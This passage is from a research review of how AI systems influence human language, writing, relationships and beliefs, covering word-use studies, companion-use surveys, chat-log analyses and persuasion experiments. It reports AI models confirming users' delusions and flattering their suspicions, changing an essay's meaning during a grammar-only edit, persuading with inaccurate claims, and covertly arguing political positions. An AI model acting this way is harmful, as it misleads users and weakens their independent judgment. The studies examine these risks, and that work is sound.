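A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared 20 AI-favoured words with 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. The podcasts were mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. On average, use of the AI-favoured words rose by about 23%, while use of the synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

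The results for individual words are more mixed. Only five of the 20 rose significantly, while "crucial" and "realm", which AI also favours, fell significantly. One of the five was "align", perhaps because technology podcasts now discuss AI alignment more. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, which seems right for a simple before-and-after comparison.

The strongest evidence that AI can change how people speak comes from an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

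Scripts and existing fashions can't explain that result, since the word each person encountered was chosen at random. But the test came minutes after the game, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" makes little difference to anyone's ideas. People also pick up words from one another to a similar degree. But hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few AI models, so a quirk of one model can spread much further than a quirk of one speaker.

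Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the podcast data, it was 15% below its control in science and technology, and 35% below in a sample covering all categories. By then the word was notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. A drop in AI-written scripts might return the word to its old level but wouldn't push it so far below, so speakers have probably been avoiding it.

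If so, people noticed a machine's habit in their own language and dropped it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of cultural resistance will be too slow. It worked for a word that newspapers and social media had mocked, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use has stayed up.

### Writing with AI help

AI could have a larger effect on writing, where it can supply whole sentences and arguments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares university students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students wrote the 86 essays, which were about self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it, and the models were given the same drafts and comments.

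They compared the versions' meanings numerically, as Dolezal and colleagues did for websites. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions made the essays less varied by moving them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where none of the human essays had been.

Even when asked to correct only the grammar, an AI model could change the meaning. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

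Because students and models revised the same drafts, differences between the writers can't explain the result. But the students never saw the models' revisions, so the comparison measures what would happen if people accepted every change. The student in that example would presumably have objected.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with real users. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all, including 12 who refused to use it for the essay. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

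The trial is weaker evidence than its random assignment suggests, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be happy to let AI write the essay, but might also have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The 70% figure also describes only the position people took, so two neutral essays can still differ in everything else.

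The same difficulty affects the study's evidence from professional life. About 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, were largely AI-written. These reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether a paper was clear or significant. If researchers let AI decide what counts as good work, they would be giving it real influence over their field. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient or more rushed to begin with.

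## How much people talk to AI and how far it influences them

AI can also influence people by talking with them, and Kulveit and colleagues asked how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. AI companion use means using a chatbot for social, emotional or romantic purposes. In recent surveys of US adults, between 6% and 35% reported this or something similar.

### What the surveys asked

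Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) asked internet users whether they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including companionship, advice on personal matters and entertainment. Verasight, a polling company, asked about emotional bonds with chatbots in *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) and about the use of companion apps in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). Vantage Point Dallas Counseling's *Artificial Romance* asked about relationships with AI.

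| Survey | What counted | Adults asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in the past six months | 4,031 internet users | 27% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | Ever felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot | 1,000 | 6% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | Ever used an AI companion app | 1,000 | 35% |
| Vantage Point | At least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI | 1,012 | 28% |

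Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on wording, as Elon's survey shows. Of the people Elon classed as companion users, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, by far the most common of the seven purposes. This category would include someone who once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem. Only 31% of the companion users, or about 8% of everyone surveyed, called their chatbot a friend. About 5% of everyone surveyed had turned to AI when lonely, and 2% had used it for romantic chat.

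Verasight drew both samples from the same panel, so the difference in the questions probably explains most of the gap between 6% and 35%, although the polls were six months apart. People can try an app without bonding with it, and 10% of adults had used one only once. The 35% is still surprisingly high, given that Elon got 27% even when it counted using an ordinary chatbot for entertainment. This may be because Verasight asked about any time in the past, rather than the past six months as Elon did, and because some people may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

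The results are closer when the questions are similar. In Elon's survey, 36% of companion users, or about 10% of all the internet users surveyed, felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Verasight's comparable figure was 6% of all adults.

Vantage Point's 28% is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. The practice counted casual sexual chat as a relationship, though one participant who had such chats said they didn't consider them relationships. This loose definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even romantic chat reached only 2% in Elon's survey.

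Sampling may explain some of the difference between the surveys. Vantage Point used SurveyMonkey's online panel and balanced it to match the census. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the Elon survey, matched and weighted members of YouGov's online panel, while Verasight recruits partly through random addresses and text messages. Balancing a sample by age and income doesn't remove people who click through a survey carelessly, and careless answers inflate estimates of rare behaviours most. If 5% of respondents chose yes or no at random, they would add about 2.5 points of false yeses, which matters little to a result of 35% but would be a large part of a result of 6%. Pollsters would have to put the same question to several panels to measure the effect of sampling.

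### What the chat records contain

AI companies can study the conversations themselves instead of relying on people's memories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, sorted messages by topic. According to a United Nations University summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, 0.4% were games or role-play, and 4.2% concerned computer programming.

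A *Harvard Business Review* article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility*, a newsletter post about the OpenAI study, points out that the article relied on online forum posts. People are probably more likely to post about confiding in an AI than about asking it for a recipe.

Euronews (2025) reported that 11% of messages in the same study involved "personal reflection, exploration and play". This category includes every message that is neither a question nor a request for work, so the messages need not be intimate. OpenAI's *Signals Global Report* calls them "expressing".

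Personal use has grown since. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations, in which the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026, again only for accounts that individuals manage. But a smaller share for work doesn't imply more companionship, because personal use also includes practical questions, such as one about a leaking tap.

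Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) used an AI model to classify about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. It classified 2.9% of them as emotional, and less than 0.5% as companionship and role-play combined. Emotional conversations included coaching and advice on dealing with other people, but not requests to write something, such as a short story.

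Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages, so their similar percentages may reflect different amounts of use. Companion chats can run to hundreds of messages, so a small share of conversations could be a larger share of messages.

The records are compatible with Elon's 27%, because the survey counts a person who asked for relationship advice once in six months as a companion user, even though that person adds almost nothing to the message count.

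### The share of conversation that involves AI

To see whether AI is taking the place of people, researchers would need to compare the two kinds of conversation:

$$r = \frac{\text{conversation with AI}}{\text{conversation with AI} + \text{conversation with people}}$$

They could measure both parts in minutes or in messages. If they counted only social time, $r$ would be 1 minus Sahoo's participation score.

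The number of messages people send to AI is easy to estimate roughly. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts its weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes about three messages per user per day. If a typical user also sends 30 messages a day to other people, an invented but modest number, $r$ is about 9%. If we still count all 30 of those but only the AI messages about relationships and personal reflection, which the average user sends about once every 17 days, $r$ falls to 0.2%.

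Those percentages would be even lower if they included speech. Minutes would also be a better unit than messages, because a text to a friend may be one word and a chatbot's reply several hundred. Time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day, could measure time spent talking with people and with chatbots if they recorded the two separately. The average also hides the people who matter most here, since a small group could have replaced most of their human conversation with chatbots without visibly changing the overall figure.

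A high ratio wouldn't prove that AI is replacing conversation with people. In Elon's survey, 11% of companion users said they would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends and family and 27% valued both similarly, but people don't always act on their preferences. The survey also found that 38% sometimes chat with AI to feel less alone, and someone who does so at three in the morning may not be giving up a conversation with anyone. A trial could test for replacement by asking a randomly chosen group of regular users to stop chatting with AI for two months and having all participants log the time they spend talking with people.

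The ratio also misclassifies some conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. The ratio counts the recipient as talking to a human. If both people did this, two AI systems would be writing to each other, but the ratio would count only the time each person spent getting drafts as AI conversation.

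The ratio excludes exchanges between AI systems. If two people's assistants negotiate a lease, the conversation those people would have had drops out of the denominator.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure something closer to lost influence than to time spent with AI. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original disempowerment paper. The team calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

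They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts their view of reality. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature against their own beliefs, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position, which distorts an action.

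This definition largely avoids the objection that adoption is not disempowerment. A programmer who lets AI write all the code may lose a skill but doesn't count as disempowered if the program is what they wanted.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers rated each conversation's situational disempowerment potential, meaning whether it could have one of these effects. They used 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe.

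| Potential for | A severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | about 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first alone would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate cases are more common. The researchers' closer analysis of action distortion used 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe, nearly 1% of the total, while their analysis of reality distortion used 7,200.

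About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use.

Claude misled people more often by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected than by making things up, which was rare. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when a user described being followed by intelligence agents. Users tended to seek this agreement and then build on it.

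Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, and some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

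The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. The stronger model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it found.

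Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward personal topics can't explain the whole increase. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took months. The people giving feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer plain errors, fewer people will click thumbs down over broken code, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the rated interactions.

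Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits Sahoo's argument that people may not notice this kind of loss. Users gave a thumbs up less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

Those approval ratings could be a problem if companies train AI on them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores responses during training by how much people tend to like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had the model choose among up to 32 responses to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average response, so this model didn't much encourage the problem or correct it.

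The study covers only Claude, and users of companion apps may have very different conversations. It also rates each conversation separately, so a person who asks Claude one small question about every decision, always in a new chat, could appear to be in full control.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments, unlike chat records, can show what a person would have believed without the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

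The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 points for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

AI's advantage in persuasion came largely from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The slower version also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

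Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction does little to protect someone who is given 37 claims in 14 minutes and has no practical way to check them.

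In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person over the control group, and AI increased them by 21p.

Most of the effect of a single conversation on opinions faded within a year. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

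These participants had agreed to hear an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

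Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 20 times as large in percentage points, but only about 10 times as large in standard deviations (0.36 versus 0.034), which use the whole range of answers.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. This is a good reason not to multiply Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 points by the number of people who use AI. But the effect may be small either because people resist arguments slipped into other conversations or because they rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. In the second case, covert persuasion could work better on subjects that people raise often,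 such as their health or relationships.

A one-point shift could also matter if a popular model pushed everyone in the same direction, since some elections are decided by less. AI can influence culture without arguing against anyone's existing views. Participants in Yakura and colleagues' study picked up a chatbot's words without noticing, and a question about economic policy wouldn't detect that kind of influence.

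*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuaded people as well outside studies as it does in them, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would be visible. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations. The effects are harder to see because an election result doesn't show which messages changed votes. A campaign could measure them by randomly choosing which voters receive AI messages, then surveying both recipients and non-recipients months later.

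Even a large effect would not show who gained the influence. When a campaign uses AI to win over voters, people still decide what to argue for, though perhaps fewer of them do. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could also pass to the companies that build the models, which can decide what positions their AI can be used to argue for.
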